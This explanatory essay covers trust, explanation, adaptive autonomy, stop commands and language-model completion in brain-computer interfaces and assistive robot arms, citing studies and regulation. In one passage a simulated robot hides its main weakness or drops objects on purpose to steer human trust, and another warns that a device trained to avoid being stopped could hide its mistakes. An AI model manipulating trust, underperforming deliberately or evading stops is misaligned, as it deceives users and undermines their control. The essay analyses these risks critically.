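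Whether the announcement is true depends on how the software produces it. A designer could have the system build each sentence from the values it used, such as the three inputs that raised the probability it assigned to the mug. A language model given only the camera image and the arm's path might generate a plausible explanation unrelated to the calculation, such as that the user usually has coffee at this time. The user might then try to correct the robot's information about their habits when the error came from the decoder.

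Explanations of AI predictions in medicine have the same weakness. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, warns that an explanation must be accurate, and that most explanation methods are designed to make a system more interpretable than it really is. Different methods can also explain the same prediction differently, a problem that *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* explored with Australian critical-care clinicians. A clinician who sees two conflicting explanations at least knows to be careful, but the user of a robot that speaks only one explanation gets no such warning.

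Even a true explanation can come too late. "I am moving to the mug because your last three commands pointed towards it" takes five to six seconds to say at an ordinary speaking rate. An arm moving at 10 centimetres a second would reach a mug 60 centimetres away in six seconds. Saying only "mug" would take less than a second. Designers would do better to offer reasons before the arm starts or after something has gone wrong, when the user can ask for them.

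Explanations after a mistake could help users learn when to expect another mistake. Haag excluded studies that gave explanations only after the task, so we can't infer much about this use from the small average benefit.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends making people check a recommendation before they accept it, for example by asking them why it might be wrong. A doctor at a keyboard can answer in a few seconds, but a BCI user with four available commands would have to answer through the decoder, which might misread the reply. It would make more sense to save such checks for actions that are hard to undo, such as pouring hot water.

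### What can a neural decoder explain?

A decoder is harder to explain than a copilot because the user can't observe its inputs. Engineers can map how much each electrode contributed to a decision, which helps them find faults. If a decoder for imagined hand movements relies mostly on electrodes near the eyes, for example, it is probably picking up blinks or eye movements. But a user who learns that one electrode supplied 40 per cent of the evidence for "right hand" still doesn't know what to do differently.

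Users would gain more from knowing whether a signal was ambiguous or unfamiliar. An ambiguous signal could mean either of two commands, so the user should try again. An unfamiliar one is unlike anything in the decoder's training data, perhaps because an electrode has come loose, and trying again won't help.

An ordinary confidence figure can hide this difference. Take an invented decoder that uses a single measure of signal strength. In training, imagined left-hand movements gave readings that averaged 10 and right-hand movements gave readings that averaged 16. Both followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. If the two commands are equally common, the probability of "left" for a reading x is:

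P(left | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(1.5(x − 13)))

A reading of 12 gives 82 per cent confidence, and a typical left-hand reading of 10 gives 99 per cent. If a loose electrode produces a reading of 2, the formula gives more than 99.9999 per cent. This is the highest of the three, although 2 is four standard deviations below even the left-hand average and so resembles the decoder's training data least.

A separate check on how far each reading lies from the training data would catch this. The screen could then show "unfamiliar signal, check the cap" instead of a percentage. For a reading of 13, which fits both commands equally well, it could show "left or right?" Both messages direct the user to a sensible response without explaining how the decoder works.

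No such check can show what the user meant, so telling users that their inattention caused an error would be a guess. It would be more honest to show a running count of how many recent commands the user has cancelled. This count would change with the quality of the signal, as the pilots' display changed with the aid's confidence.

Systems like NI-ACT may have no list of goals to report, so a preview of the intended grasp would probably help the user more than any explanation of the network.

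### What makers have to tell users

Laws and official guidance mostly call for makers to give general information about a device, but the pilots benefited from information about the specific case they were facing. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to provide instructions that state the system's accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. An implanted BCI that uses AI would normally count as high-risk. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these requirements to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2028 at the latest.

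Users could learn from instructions of this kind that an arm does worse on cluttered tables, but not how good the brain signal is at a given moment. Article 13 is also about informing "deployers", which the Act defines to exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital would be a deployer, but a person who uses a BCI at home to pour a drink would not.

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. A BCI therefore needs a stop command that does not depend on the decoder. Awareness of overreliance will probably help less, since a person can know about the tendency in general and still not know which recommendation is wrong.

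In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The agencies ask makers to communicate a device's intended use, performance and limitations, and its logic where available. This order of priorities fits Haag's finding that explanations add little to advice. The agencies also count patients among the audience and ask makers to consider when people need each piece of information, which Article 13 leaves largely open.

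In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* (September 2026), the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, argues that policy should cover the whole infrastructure behind AI-powered neurotechnology, including its models, cloud services and business practices, not just individuals' data. The group warns that such systems could shape people's thinking through continuous feedback, though it acknowledges that many of these capabilities are unevenly developed. Better displays would do little about these concerns, because a robotic arm could show accurate confidence figures for every cup while its maker used the same brain recordings for another purpose.

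People who have taken part in implant trials set out their priorities in the BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026). The recommendations cover 13 areas of research practice, including informed consent, the privacy of brain data and care after a trial ends. The coalition wants people considering a trial to get contact details for peer groups and help judging the trial's credibility, clinical support and plans for afterwards.

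This is mostly information about the people and institutions behind a device, which a display of the software's reasoning could not provide. Peer contact might also fill a gap in the instructions, because someone who has lived with an implant can describe how control changes when they are tired or after a year of use. Their experience may not apply to a different implant or decoder, so new users would still need up-to-date figures for their own implant and decoder.

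## Can a device adjust its own autonomy to the user's trust and corrections?

Several experimental devices have adjusted their own autonomy, though mostly in small studies. The right amount of help depends on the task, the brain signal and how tired the user is. Researchers have tried four ways of setting that amount.

| What sets the level | Input | Rule | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Requests for more or less help | Each request shifts the settings by a step | A new limit on the machine's share of control |
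| The machine's confidence | How well the user's commands fit a goal, or how near the goal is | More confidence brings more authority | The machine's share at each moment |
| An estimate of trust | Takeovers, successes and failures | Compare them with a model of how people behave at each level of trust | More cautious control, a different order of tasks, or a warning |
| The brain's response to mistakes | EEG just after the machine acts | Classify the response as "error" or "no error" | A cancelled or changed action |

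Only the experiments on the last method used brain signals. In the others, people used hand controls, moved their own arms, or watched a robot and intervened.

### Letting users set the level

Gopinath and colleagues let 17 people adjust the curve that converts a robot's confidence into its share of control. Three numbers define the curve: the confidence at which help begins, the confidence at which help stops increasing, and the robot's maximum share of control. Between attempts, users said "more", "less", "little more" or "little less", and an operator changed the numbers to match.

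Suppose help begins at a confidence of 0.3 and reaches its maximum share, 60 per cent, at 0.7. At a confidence of 0.5, the robot has 30 per cent of the control. When the user says "more", each number moves by 0.1, so help begins at 0.2 and reaches 70 per cent at 0.6. The robot's share at a confidence of 0.5 is now:

0.7 × (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.525

One word causes a big jump because Gopinath and colleagues changed several numbers at once so that users would notice the difference. If the user now says "less", the step is half as big, which keeps the settings from swinging back and forth. The share then falls to about 46 per cent.

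Tuning took ten minutes on average. In seven of the 34 rounds, users settled on a level of help that left them slower than the maximum level they had already tried. Gopinath and colleagues take this as a sign that some people prefer control to speed. But they counted a round as slower if the averages differed by one standard error, and each average came from about three attempts. If the two settings were equally fast, chance alone would produce five or six such rounds.

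Better evidence comes from what users did before the second task, when they could adjust their settings again. The 13 uninjured users reduced the help, although their performance got worse. The four users with spinal cord injuries increased it and did better. This supports letting people choose, and it is another reason not to base the level of help for disabled users on what healthy volunteers prefer.

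A BCI user who can speak could tune a robot arm in the same way. Someone who can't would have to send each request through the decoder or ask a carer to try different settings. Ten minutes of tuning is reasonable once, but tedious if the brain signal changes every day. Saving settings for good and bad days might make daily tuning unnecessary.

### Taking more control as confidence grows

*Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, an early report by Dragan and Srinivasa, tested timid and aggressive assistance on eight students, who moved a robot's arm by moving their own. The students had to grasp the farther of two objects. On half the tasks the robot helped them towards it, and on the other half the robot first headed for the nearer one.

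The robot's confidence depended only on distance:

c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Here d is the distance to the object the robot has chosen, and D is the distance at which the confidence c reaches zero. With timid help, the robot's share of control increased with c but levelled off before the robot had full control. With aggressive help, the robot took control as soon as c passed a threshold.

Tasks took about 30 seconds longer when the robot had the wrong goal. They took 19 seconds longer on average with aggressive help than with timid help, but the researchers gave the robot the wrong goal half the time, so that average is a poor guide to a robot that is wrong one time in ten. On hard tasks where the robot had the right goal, every participant was faster with aggressive help.

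The confidence measure also made mistakes worse because the wrong object was nearer, so the robot could be quite confident while moving toward it. After seeing such an error, participants said they no longer trusted the aggressive version and couldn't tell from its movement whether it was right. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) concludes from a user study that the robot's share of control should depend on its confidence in both itself and the user, and on who the user is.

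A robot can also give control back when none of its known goals fits. The robot in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) does this, then learns the new goal by observing the user carry out the task and adds it to its list. This method did better than earlier ones when the user's goal was missing from the list. It would help in cases like the drawer that was not among the robot's possible goals.

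With a BCI, however, commands may fit no goal because the decoder is misreading them. The software would then withdraw its help when the user most needed it, and might learn a "goal" from noise. Before doing either, it would need to rule out an unfamiliar brain signal with the kind of check described earlier.

### Estimating trust from behaviour

*Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) studies people who supervise a robot and occasionally take over. Xu and Gregory Dudek's model, OPTIMo, assigns a probability to each level of trust the supervisor might have and updates these probabilities from moment to moment based on the interaction so far. Each person has a separate version of the model. When estimated trust falls, the robot switches to more cautious control. Xu reports efficiency gains in controlled experiments and in field trials with drones, wheeled robots and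 cars.

An invented example shows why the method may transfer badly to BCIs. Suppose people who trust a robot take over in 10 per cent of attempts and people who distrust it take over in 40 per cent. The software starts with even odds and then sees five attempts without a takeover. The probability that the person trusts the robot rises to 88 per cent:

0.9⁵ / (0.9⁵ + 0.6⁵) = 0.88

If a user has paralysis and can hardly ever take over, the true takeover rates might be 1 per cent with trust and 5 per cent without it. The same five attempts without a takeover should then raise the probability of trust only to 55 per cent. A model trained on people with joysticks would give the lack of takeovers too much weight and overestimate this user's trust.

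*Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) also criticises models like OPTIMo, but for a different reason. They have no mathematical account of how trust settles as a person keeps working with the same robot. The paper recommends using a beta distribution instead. The simplest version counts good and bad experiences, starting each count at one. After eight good and two bad experiences, the trust estimate is 9/12, or 0.75, and another bad one lowers it to 0.69. After 80 good and 20 bad, another bad one lowers it only from 0.794 to 0.786. This is a sensible way to describe a settled opinion, but the estimate would fall slowly if a user lost trust in an implant whose signal had recently faded.

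A robot can also plan around its estimate of trust. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had a robot clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. As it reached for each object, the person could let it continue or pick up the object themselves. The team gained 3 points if the robot moved the glass safely, lost 9 if it broke it, and got nothing if the person stepped in. If p is the probability that the robot will succeed, leaving the glass to it pays off on average when:

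3p − 9(1 − p) > 0

This means p must be above 0.75. Dropping a bottle carried no penalty, so even a distrustful person had no reason to step in. The trust-aware robot therefore began with the bottles and left the glass until last, while a comparison robot began with the glass because it was worth the most.

Chen and colleagues tested this with 201 people who watched videos online and 20 who worked with a real robot. People stepped in to take the glass 31 per cent less often with the trust-aware robot online, and 71 per cent less often in person. The robot never failed in these tests, so stepping in always lost the team points.

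The order of the objects clearly mattered, but the robot may not have needed to estimate trust to find that order. Average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. A model of people's choices that included trust fitted the data only slightly better than one without it, despite having more adjustable parameters. A fixed rule of "low-risk objects first" would probably have worked about as well.

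Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada (2020) used an estimate of the user's trust to trigger prompts, but left the user to decide whether to rely on the automation. In their online experiment, 116 people inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone whose automatic inspection became less reliable in bad weather. If someone kept using automatic inspection when manual inspection would have been better, the system showed a cue to make them reconsider. Simple cues significantly improved the decisions of people who were relying on the drone too much. To do the same, a copilot would need a current estimate of how well the user performs without it, which it could get only from regular periods of unaided control.

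### When the machine rates the user

Broad, Schultz and colleagues (*Trust Adaptation Leads to Lower Control Effort in Shared Control*, 2016) designed a crane system in which "trust" means the machine's trust in the user. People used a game controller to draw a path through a maze for a load hanging from a simulated crane. An automatic controller moved the crane so that the load followed the path about a second later. After each maze, the system compared the drawn path with the load's actual path and set a trust score, τ, between 0.1 and 1. A large gap, which meant that the user had drawn a path the crane couldn't follow well, led to a lower score.

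The system multiplied the user's speed by τ and filtered out movements faster than this many cycles a second:

ω = 2.9τ³ + 0.1

With a score of 1, the limit is 3 cycles a second, which lets through almost all of a person's joystick movements. With a score of 0.5, the user moves at half speed and the limit is 0.46 cycles a second, so the filter smooths out any back-and-forth movement that takes less than about two seconds.

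Broad and colleagues analysed results from 20 people. Half had scores that changed throughout the session, and the other half kept the score they had after practice. In the hardest mazes, the controller did less work for the group whose scores changed. There was no significant difference in the easier mazes.

The study judged performance only by how hard the controller worked, not by completion times or collisions. Slowing a person's commands can easily reduce that work, so the reduction doesn't show that the person steered better. The controller also worked less for the seven people whose scores rose, even though they could move faster by the end. But both groups improved during the session, so practice may explain that.

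With a BCI, the score would reflect the combined performance of the user and the decoder. A skilled user with a loose electrode would get a low score, and the arm would slow down. Slowing the arm when the signal is noisy may well be wise, but the user should know that noise is the reason.

### Reading disagreement from the brain

Some systems already cancel wrong commands by detecting an error-related potential, the EEG response to a noticed mistake. This response arises about a quarter of a second after someone sees an unexpected event and takes no effort or training, which makes it attractive for people who have few other ways to object.

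The detector has to be timed to the event that triggers the response, but an arm that moves smoothly towards the wrong cup gives no clear moment. *Error-related potentials-based human-robot intelligent system* (Wang, 2022) solved this by having a wheeled robot display its intended direction on a screen before it turned. The detector was right 77.6 per cent of the time.

What that accuracy is worth depends on how often the copilot errs. Suppose a copilot picks the right object 90 times in 100, and the detector is equally accurate for right and wrong choices. It will catch about 8 of the 10 mistakes, but it will also object to 20 of the 90 correct choices. If the arm stops every time, more than 70 per cent of the stops will be needless:

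20.2 / (20.2 + 7.8) = 0.72

With these figures, stopping can still be worthwhile, but only if each caught mistake saves at least 2.6 times as much time as each needless stop wastes.

Switching to the other object is riskier. If there are only two objects and the arm switches whenever the detector reports an error, it ends up at the right one 77.6 per cent of the time, however accurate the copilot is. Switching would therefore raise accuracy if the copilot was right 60 per cent of the time, but lower it if the copilot was right 90 per cent of the time.

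A better approach is to treat the detection as evidence and update the copilot's belief. A 90 per cent belief in the mug corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. One detected error multiplies those odds by 0.224/0.776, lowering the belief to 72 per cent. The arm might then slow down. A second detection would lower the belief to 43 per cent, and the arm should then stop or switch. This assumes that the two detections are independent, which they may not be if the user is tense or blinking.

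Wang's second system uses a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The controller takes the detector's output as one input among others, so it can learn how much weight to give it. The system finished a navigation task 14.1 per cent faster in a simulation where the detector was right 70 per cent of the time, and 14.9 per cent faster in an experiment with real participants.

A device can also detect the brain's response to an error without knowing in advance when the error might occur. Lopes-Dias and colleagues (2019) had 15 people steer a robot arm with their hand, and sometimes halted the arm unexpectedly. Their detector, which ran continuously, recognised the response in 70 per cent of the trials with a halt and raised no false alarm in about 87 per cent of the others. If an arm went wrong in 10 out of 100 trials, a detector with these rates would catch 7 of the 10 mistakes and raise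 about 12 false alarms. A sudden halt is also easier to notice than a gradual drift towards the wrong cup.

False alarms could affect trust as well as speed. If the arm stops on its way to the right cup when the user has done nothing, the surprise might well produce another error response, which the system could treat as confirmation that the cup was wrong. With a short message such as "stopped: possible error detected", the user would at least know why the arm stopped.

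### A device that keeps changing

Farhadi and colleagues warn that users get frustrated with systems and lose trust in them when the systems behave unpredictably or often override commands without a clear reason. A device that keeps changing its share of control is harder to predict, even if every change is an improvement.

Users learn to compensate for the help they get. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) found that participants could overcome a robot's assistance and reach their goal, but had to correct for the new way the robot moved. Suppose the software pulls the arm right at 10 centimetres a second, the user wants to go straight ahead, and each has half the control. The user learns to cancel the pull by pushing left at 10 centimetres a second. If the software's share then rises to 70 per cent, the same push is no longer enough, and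 the arm drifts right at 4 centimetres a second. If the share falls to 30 per cent, the push is too strong, and the arm drifts left at the same speed.

A device could reduce this problem by using a few named levels, such as "low", "medium" and "high", and announcing each change. It could also change level only between tasks, as the robot did in Gopinath and colleagues' study. Limiting each change helps too. If the machine's share can move by at most 10 percentage points per task, going from 30 to 70 per cent takes four tasks, which gives the user time to adjust.

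A device that adjusts slowly also reacts late to sudden problems. An electrode can come loose in a second, and the user shouldn't have to do four more tasks with a useless signal before the device responds. The device could pause as soon as the signal fails and still change its normal level of help slowly. Pausing is usually better than handing over full control, which would leave the user steering with the failed signal.

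### When both sides adapt

The user and the machine may also adapt to each other at the same time. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that uses this to guide the user towards a more effective strategy, sometimes against the user's preference, while estimating how willing the user is to change. If the user won't adapt, the robot switches to the user's preferred strategy to keep their trust. In an experiment, teams performed better with this robot than with one that always followed the participant's preference, and participants still trusted the adaptive robot highly.

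Pushing for the robot's choice is reasonable when the disagreement is about which route to take, but much less reasonable when it is about which cup the user wants, since the user can't be wrong about that. The method also depends on measuring the user's persistence correctly. Nikolaidis and colleagues designed their robot to comply with stubborn people, but a noisy decoder can make a stubborn person seem willing to give way. Suppose a BCI user insists on going left, but the decoder reads "right" four times in ten. The software would register a user who often gives way, so the robot may keep pushing. The people with the worst decoders would then face the most pushing.

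Errors can also reinforce each other. A user who sees the arm go wrong may change mental strategy, as the piano players did, which makes the decoder misread more commands. The copilot then takes more control because the commands are less useful, and the user, seeing even less effect, changes strategy again. Designers could break this cycle by letting only one side change at a time, for example by updating the copilot only between practice sessions.

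### Raising trust without deserving it

A system that can influence trust can also raise it too far. Starting with the low-risk objects worked well in the table-clearing experiment because the robot could also handle the glass. A robot that was good with bottles but bad with glasses would have earned the same trust by clearing the bottles.

Chen and colleagues explored this in simulation, with a robot that dropped the glass nine times in ten. When they programmed it to maximise trust, it reached for the glass first. People trust the robot least at the start, so they were most likely to take the glass themselves at that point, which maximised trust by keeping them from seeing the robot's main weakness.

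When Chen and colleagues programmed the robot to maximise the team's score, it reached for the can first to gauge the person's trust. If the person let it continue, it dropped the bottles on purpose so that the person would trust it less and step in to save the glass. This version scored better on average (−1.36 against −1.65), which shows that more trust is not always better for the team. But users probably wouldn't welcome an assistive arm that fakes incompetence, and someone who can't lift the glass couldn't step in anyway. Chen and colleagues point out that their arm couldn't talk, but a label warning that it often drops glasses would have lowered trust honestly.

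Xu's more cautious control is easier to defend if it makes the robot more reliable, because the user then has a good reason to trust it again. If the robot moves more slowly but picks the wrong cup just as often, any recovery in trust is undeserved. Makers could tell whether renewed trust is deserved by comparing the success rate users expect with the actual rate, before and after the device adapts.

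### A stop command that works at every level

However the level of help is set, the user needs a stop command that works fully at every level and at any distance from the object. Users of Downey and colleagues' robotic arm steered away, but that can't replace a stop command because steering loses its effect as the hand gets close to the object.

The best channel for a stop command is one that bypasses the decoder, such as the jaw clench in the kitchen study or a switch beside the head. Some people have no reliable movement left and would have to stop the device with a brain signal. Suppose the decoder recognises 80 per cent of attempts to stop and each attempt takes a second. If the attempts are independent, at least one of two will succeed 96 per cent of the time, but one time in five the first will fail and the arm will keep moving for at least another second. At 10 centimetres a second,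 it would travel at least 10 centimetres further, so it should slow down well before it reaches the user's face.

Making the decoder more sensitive would catch more attempts to stop the arm but also cause more false stops. If the decoder checks once a second and wrongly detects a stop in 1 per cent of checks, it will interrupt 18 per cent of 20-second movements. For a user who depends on a brain signal to stop the arm, it may be safer if the arm pauses by default before it touches anything and continues only when the user confirms.

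Designers also have to choose what "stop" does. Opening the hand could drop a hot drink, and giving the decoder control could make the arm move again. Holding still with the grip closed is usually safer.

The device should also not learn from stop commands. In the table-clearing experiment, the team scored nothing when the person stepped in, so the robot planned its actions to make stepping in less likely. A device trained in the same way to avoid being stopped could learn to hide its mistakes. If each stop led the device to offer less help, a user who depends on that help would have a reason not to stop it. Pressing stop should therefore end the movement but keep the level of help the same until the user asks to change it.

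## Whose words are they when a language model finishes a decoded sentence?

Speech decoders produce sentences that are partly a reading of the user's brain signals and partly a guess based on what people usually say. The user can reasonably count as the author if they see the sentence and can change it before anyone acts on it. Checking it first is easy enough with an email but much harder in a conversation or an emergency.

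A wrong word is also harder for other people to notice than a wrong cup. Only the user knows what they meant, and listeners have no reason to question a fluent sentence.

### From attempted speech to a sentence

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how one man used a speech decoder for nearly two years. He is the user whose independence at home UC Davis Health announced in June 2026. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, and can no longer speak intelligibly. When he tries to speak, 256 electrodes record activity in the part of his brain that controls speech movements.

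Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network turns these recordings into probabilities for silence and for each of the 39 phonemes of American English, units of sound such as the "w" in "water". A language model then looks for word sequences that fit the phonemes, using a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words, and the most likely words appear on a screen as he speaks. When he stops, the system repeats the search more thoroughly, and a large language model rescores the best candidates.

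In simplified form, each candidate sentence gets this score:

score = log P(signals | sentence) + w × log P(sentence)

P(signals | sentence) measures how well the brain signals fit the sentence, and P(sentence) is the probability the language model gives that sentence. The weight w sets how much the language model affects the result.

The language model does a lot of the work. He, Siok and Wang (2026), in *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, give figures from an earlier implant study by Willett and colleagues, in which the network got 19.7 per cent of phonemes wrong. If those errors fell at random, a word of four phonemes would come out entirely right only 42 per cent of the time:

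0.803⁴ = 0.42

With the language model, the error rate for whole words was 23.8 per cent, compared with the 58 per cent this rough calculation suggests.

Other implants use language models in a similar way. Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* describes one that decodes attempted finger movements on a keyboard, then passes the letters through a predictive language model.

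### When a common word beats a name

In an invented example, a user tries to say "I need Walter", meaning his carer. The brain signals favour "Walter" over "water" by 4 to 1. The language model favours "water" by 20 to 1, because people say "I need water" far more often. With w set to 1, "water" wins by 5 to 1:

20 / 4 = 5

Suppose a user tries to say "I need Walter", the decoder produces "I need wolter", and the language model changes it to "I need water". Somebody brings a glass of water instead of getting Walter from the next room. If the screen had shown "I need wolter", a listener would have asked what it meant.

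Halving the language model's weight brings the odds close to even:

20^0.5 / 4 = 1.12

With a lower weight, the language model also corrects fewer of the decoder's mistakes. Suppose the user now says "I am warm", but a noisy signal favours "worn" by 3 to 1, while the language model favours "warm" by 6 to 1.

| Weight w | The user says "Walter" | The user says "warm" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "water" wins 5 to 1 | "warm" wins 2 to 1 |
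| 0.5 | "water" wins 1.1 to 1 | "worn" wins 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.25 | "Walter" wins 1.9 to 1 | "worn" wins 1.9 to 1 |

No single weight gets both sentences right. "Walter" needs a weight below 0.46, and "warm" needs one above 0.61.

It would be better to give the language model the carer's name, Walter. If that cut the model's odds for "water" over "Walter" to 3 to 1, "Walter" would win by 4 to 3 at full weight, and "warm" would still be right. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Neurons to Conversation* that storing such information should require the user's consent, and that users should be able to inspect, correct and delete it. A name missing from the vocabulary can't win at any weight, just as the robot arm couldn't help with a drawer missing from its list of goals.

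### Nearly two years of one man's conversations

The man in Card and colleagues' study used his BCI for more than 3,800 hours at home with no researchers present. He communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. He had previously communicated at 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse and at 6.8 through people who had learned to interpret his speech.

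After each sentence, he rated how well the system had decoded it. By his ratings, 53.3 per cent of sentences were right at once, he corrected another 12.9 per cent, 26.1 per cent were mostly correct, and the remaining 8 per cent or so were wrong.

These results are much less tidy than the headline accuracy of more than 99 per cent, which comes from tests in which he read sentences from a screen. His own sentences averaged 10.7 words. If the system got 99.2 per cent of words right and errors fell at random, about 92 per cent of such sentences would be perfect:

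0.992^10.7 = 0.92

Part of the gap comes from how he spoke. He came to prefer mouthing words silently because it took less effort. In the reading tests, silent speech was decoded with 96.5 per cent accuracy, and at that rate about 68 per cent of sentences would be perfect. He also used the older decoder for most of the study. Card and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy in free conversation was not consistently as high as in the tests.

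The man rated the sentences himself, since nobody else knew what he had meant to say. He was strict about what counted as correct, so "cat" for "cats" did not pass. But a sentence was "mostly correct" if at least two-thirds of its words were right, which can leave the meaning badly wrong. One sentence with that rating was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". It is grammatical, and a stranger would not know which words to doubt.

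### Checking and correcting

At first, the man could correct a sentence only by choosing among the system's five most likely versions. From day 462 after surgery, he could select a wrong word and choose a replacement from a list. Later updates let him ask for new suggestions and insert or delete words. He controlled the screens by looking at buttons or moving a cursor with the implant. In the 23,566 sentences he corrected, he changed about one word in eight.

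The lists offer replacements that suit the context, so they may omit the unusual word he needs. He can then spell it aloud or use an on-screen keyboard.

In the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, the user estimates that when he opens the correction screen, he gets the sentence completely right 30 to 40 per cent of the time. He can nearly always fix a word or two. If a sentence is "completely hot garbage", he marks it as incorrect without trying to fix it. That makes sense because a listener can also tell that such a sentence has failed, so correcting it matters less than correcting a wrong sentence that sounds fine.

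He also points out that the decoder works much better with more context and has trouble with sentences of about three words or fewer. In a long sentence, the language model can use the other words to work out a doubtful one. But "turn it up" and "turn it off" are both likely, so the decoder has to rely almost entirely on the brain signal to tell them apart.

In an emergency, a user may well speak in short sentences and have no time to check them. The man turned off the rating screen three or four times a week, either because he was moving his chair out of the eye tracker's range or because he needed to talk quickly in an emergency. By his estimate, this affected less than 1 per cent of his sentences. Turning off the screen in an emergency is sensible, but it removes a check when a mistake could do the most harm. A few fixed emergency phrases, such as "I can't breathe", would depend less on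 the language model. For people with ALS who use a decoder at home, He and colleagues recommend a phrase bank.

### Context, retraining and privacy

From day 361, the system also gave the language model the man's recent sentences, so that it could choose words that suited the conversation. This should help with short replies, but it also lets one mistake lead to another. If the system decodes a sentence wrongly as "I need water" and the mistake stays uncorrected, the model is more likely to choose "glass" in the next sentence and less likely to choose a person's name.

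The ratings can have a longer-lasting effect, because the system retrains the decoder on sentences that the man confirms as correct. If he confirmed "I need water" by accident, the decoder would learn to treat his brain signals for "Walter" as "water". He told the researchers that he pressed the wrong rating on less than 1 per cent of sentences. A few wrong labels among tens of thousands of correct ones probably do little harm, unless they keep affecting the same rare word.

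The man can also switch on a privacy mode, which puts a red border round the screen and stops the system saving any brain data or text. He can still talk as usual. The published accuracy figures therefore leave out his most private conversations, and the decoder can't learn from them. That seems a fair trade-off for being able to speak without a record.

### How much comes from the brain?

Gorenshtein and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a BCI's output comes from the user and how much from the language model. They studied spellers, which are much simpler than speech decoders. The user looks at a grid of letters whose rows and columns flash in turn. When the letter they want flashes, their brain produces a response called the P300, and the computer works out the letter from the timing of these responses.

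Yesil Science's *AI corrects brain computer interface spelling errors* (2026) reports that researchers used 25 language models to re-decode 3,373 recorded selections by 47 people with ALS. They measured how far the brain signals and the language model each moved the final probabilities. The brain signals' share averaged 91.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 89.6 to 93.4), and the language model's averaged 8.6 per cent. The language model's median share was only 2.9 per cent, so a minority of cases in which it contributed more raised its average.

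In 4.4 per cent of selections, the system chose the right letter only because of the language model. That is a small share of letters but a larger share of words. If such rescues happened at random, about one five-letter word in five would contain at least one:

1 − 0.956⁵ = 0.20

The 4.4 per cent includes only the letters that the language model corrected. To know whether the model helped overall, one would have to subtract the letters that were right in the brain signals but that the model changed, as in the case of Walter.

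The figure of 0.914 can't be assumed to hold for speech decoders. A speller chooses from a few dozen symbols, has the exact time of each flash, and can repeat the flashes until the evidence is strong. A speech decoder records each attempted word once, has no markers for where one phoneme ends and the next begins, and chooses among 125,000 words. Because the evidence is weaker and there are more options, the language model can affect the result far more. It also scores whole sentences, so a change to one word can alter its neighbours.

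The figure may not hold for newer spellers. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* describes earlier work in which the language model GPT-2 predicted whole words. If a user picks three letters and accepts the other six from a prediction, the share of brain evidence in those three letters is a poor guide to who wrote the word.

For speech, researchers could measure the split between the brain and the language model by decoding the same recordings several times, giving the model a different weight each time, and counting the words that change. Khajehnejad and colleagues want every study to report such a comparison. It would show how many words depend on the choice of model, but it would not give one true share for the brain, because some model has to turn phonemes into words.

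### Rewriting after the decoder has finished

A language model can also rewrite text that a decoder has already produced. This is riskier than rescoring because the model no longer has the brain evidence. In the Walter example, a rescoring model has to overcome odds of 4 to 1, but a model that receives just "I need waltr" has only the spelling as evidence.

Gorenshtein and colleagues tested rewriting in a second study, which Yesil Science's *AI changes the meaning of brain signals* (2026) summarises. They added simulated typing errors to messages and had 20 language models restore them, producing more than 4.2 million outputs. Some of the messages used vocabulary from message banking, in which people with ALS save phrases for later use. In those messages, the models changed the meaning 2.2 per cent of the time when the text had no errors and 60.3 per cent of the time when 40 per cent of characters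 were wrong.

The high figure is unsurprising, since nobody could reliably restore a message with 40 per cent of its characters wrong. The problem is that the models produced a fluent sentence anyway. Once 20 to 30 per cent of characters were wrong, fluent errors outnumbered useful repairs. Telling the models to edit cautiously or to decline when unsure helped, but even under the best policy they changed the meaning of 18 per cent of messages.

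The models' confidence was also a poor guide to whether a particular message was safe to send. Of the outputs for which the models stated at least 90 per cent confidence, 28.4 per cent did not match the original meaning. The scores did rank outputs fairly well, with a randomly chosen faithful output scoring higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one about 83 per cent of the time. A designer could therefore use the scores to decide which messages the user should check first, but should not show them as percentages.

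These results come from simulated typing errors, which follow different patterns from real decoder errors. AI and human judgements in the study also agreed only moderately, so the exact rates of changed meaning are uncertain. Still, the results are a good reason to give the language model several candidates, along with the brain evidence for each, and let it choose among them, as Card and colleagues' system does.

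### Drafting for the user

Some systems go further and write whole phrases for the user. 张 (2026), in *无需逐字拼写*, describes ChatBCI-Assist, a Rutgers University speller that bases its suggestions on the user's selections and the conversation so far. A user who wants to say "I want water" might get the suggestion "Please pour me a glass of water", which they can accept or ignore and keep spelling.

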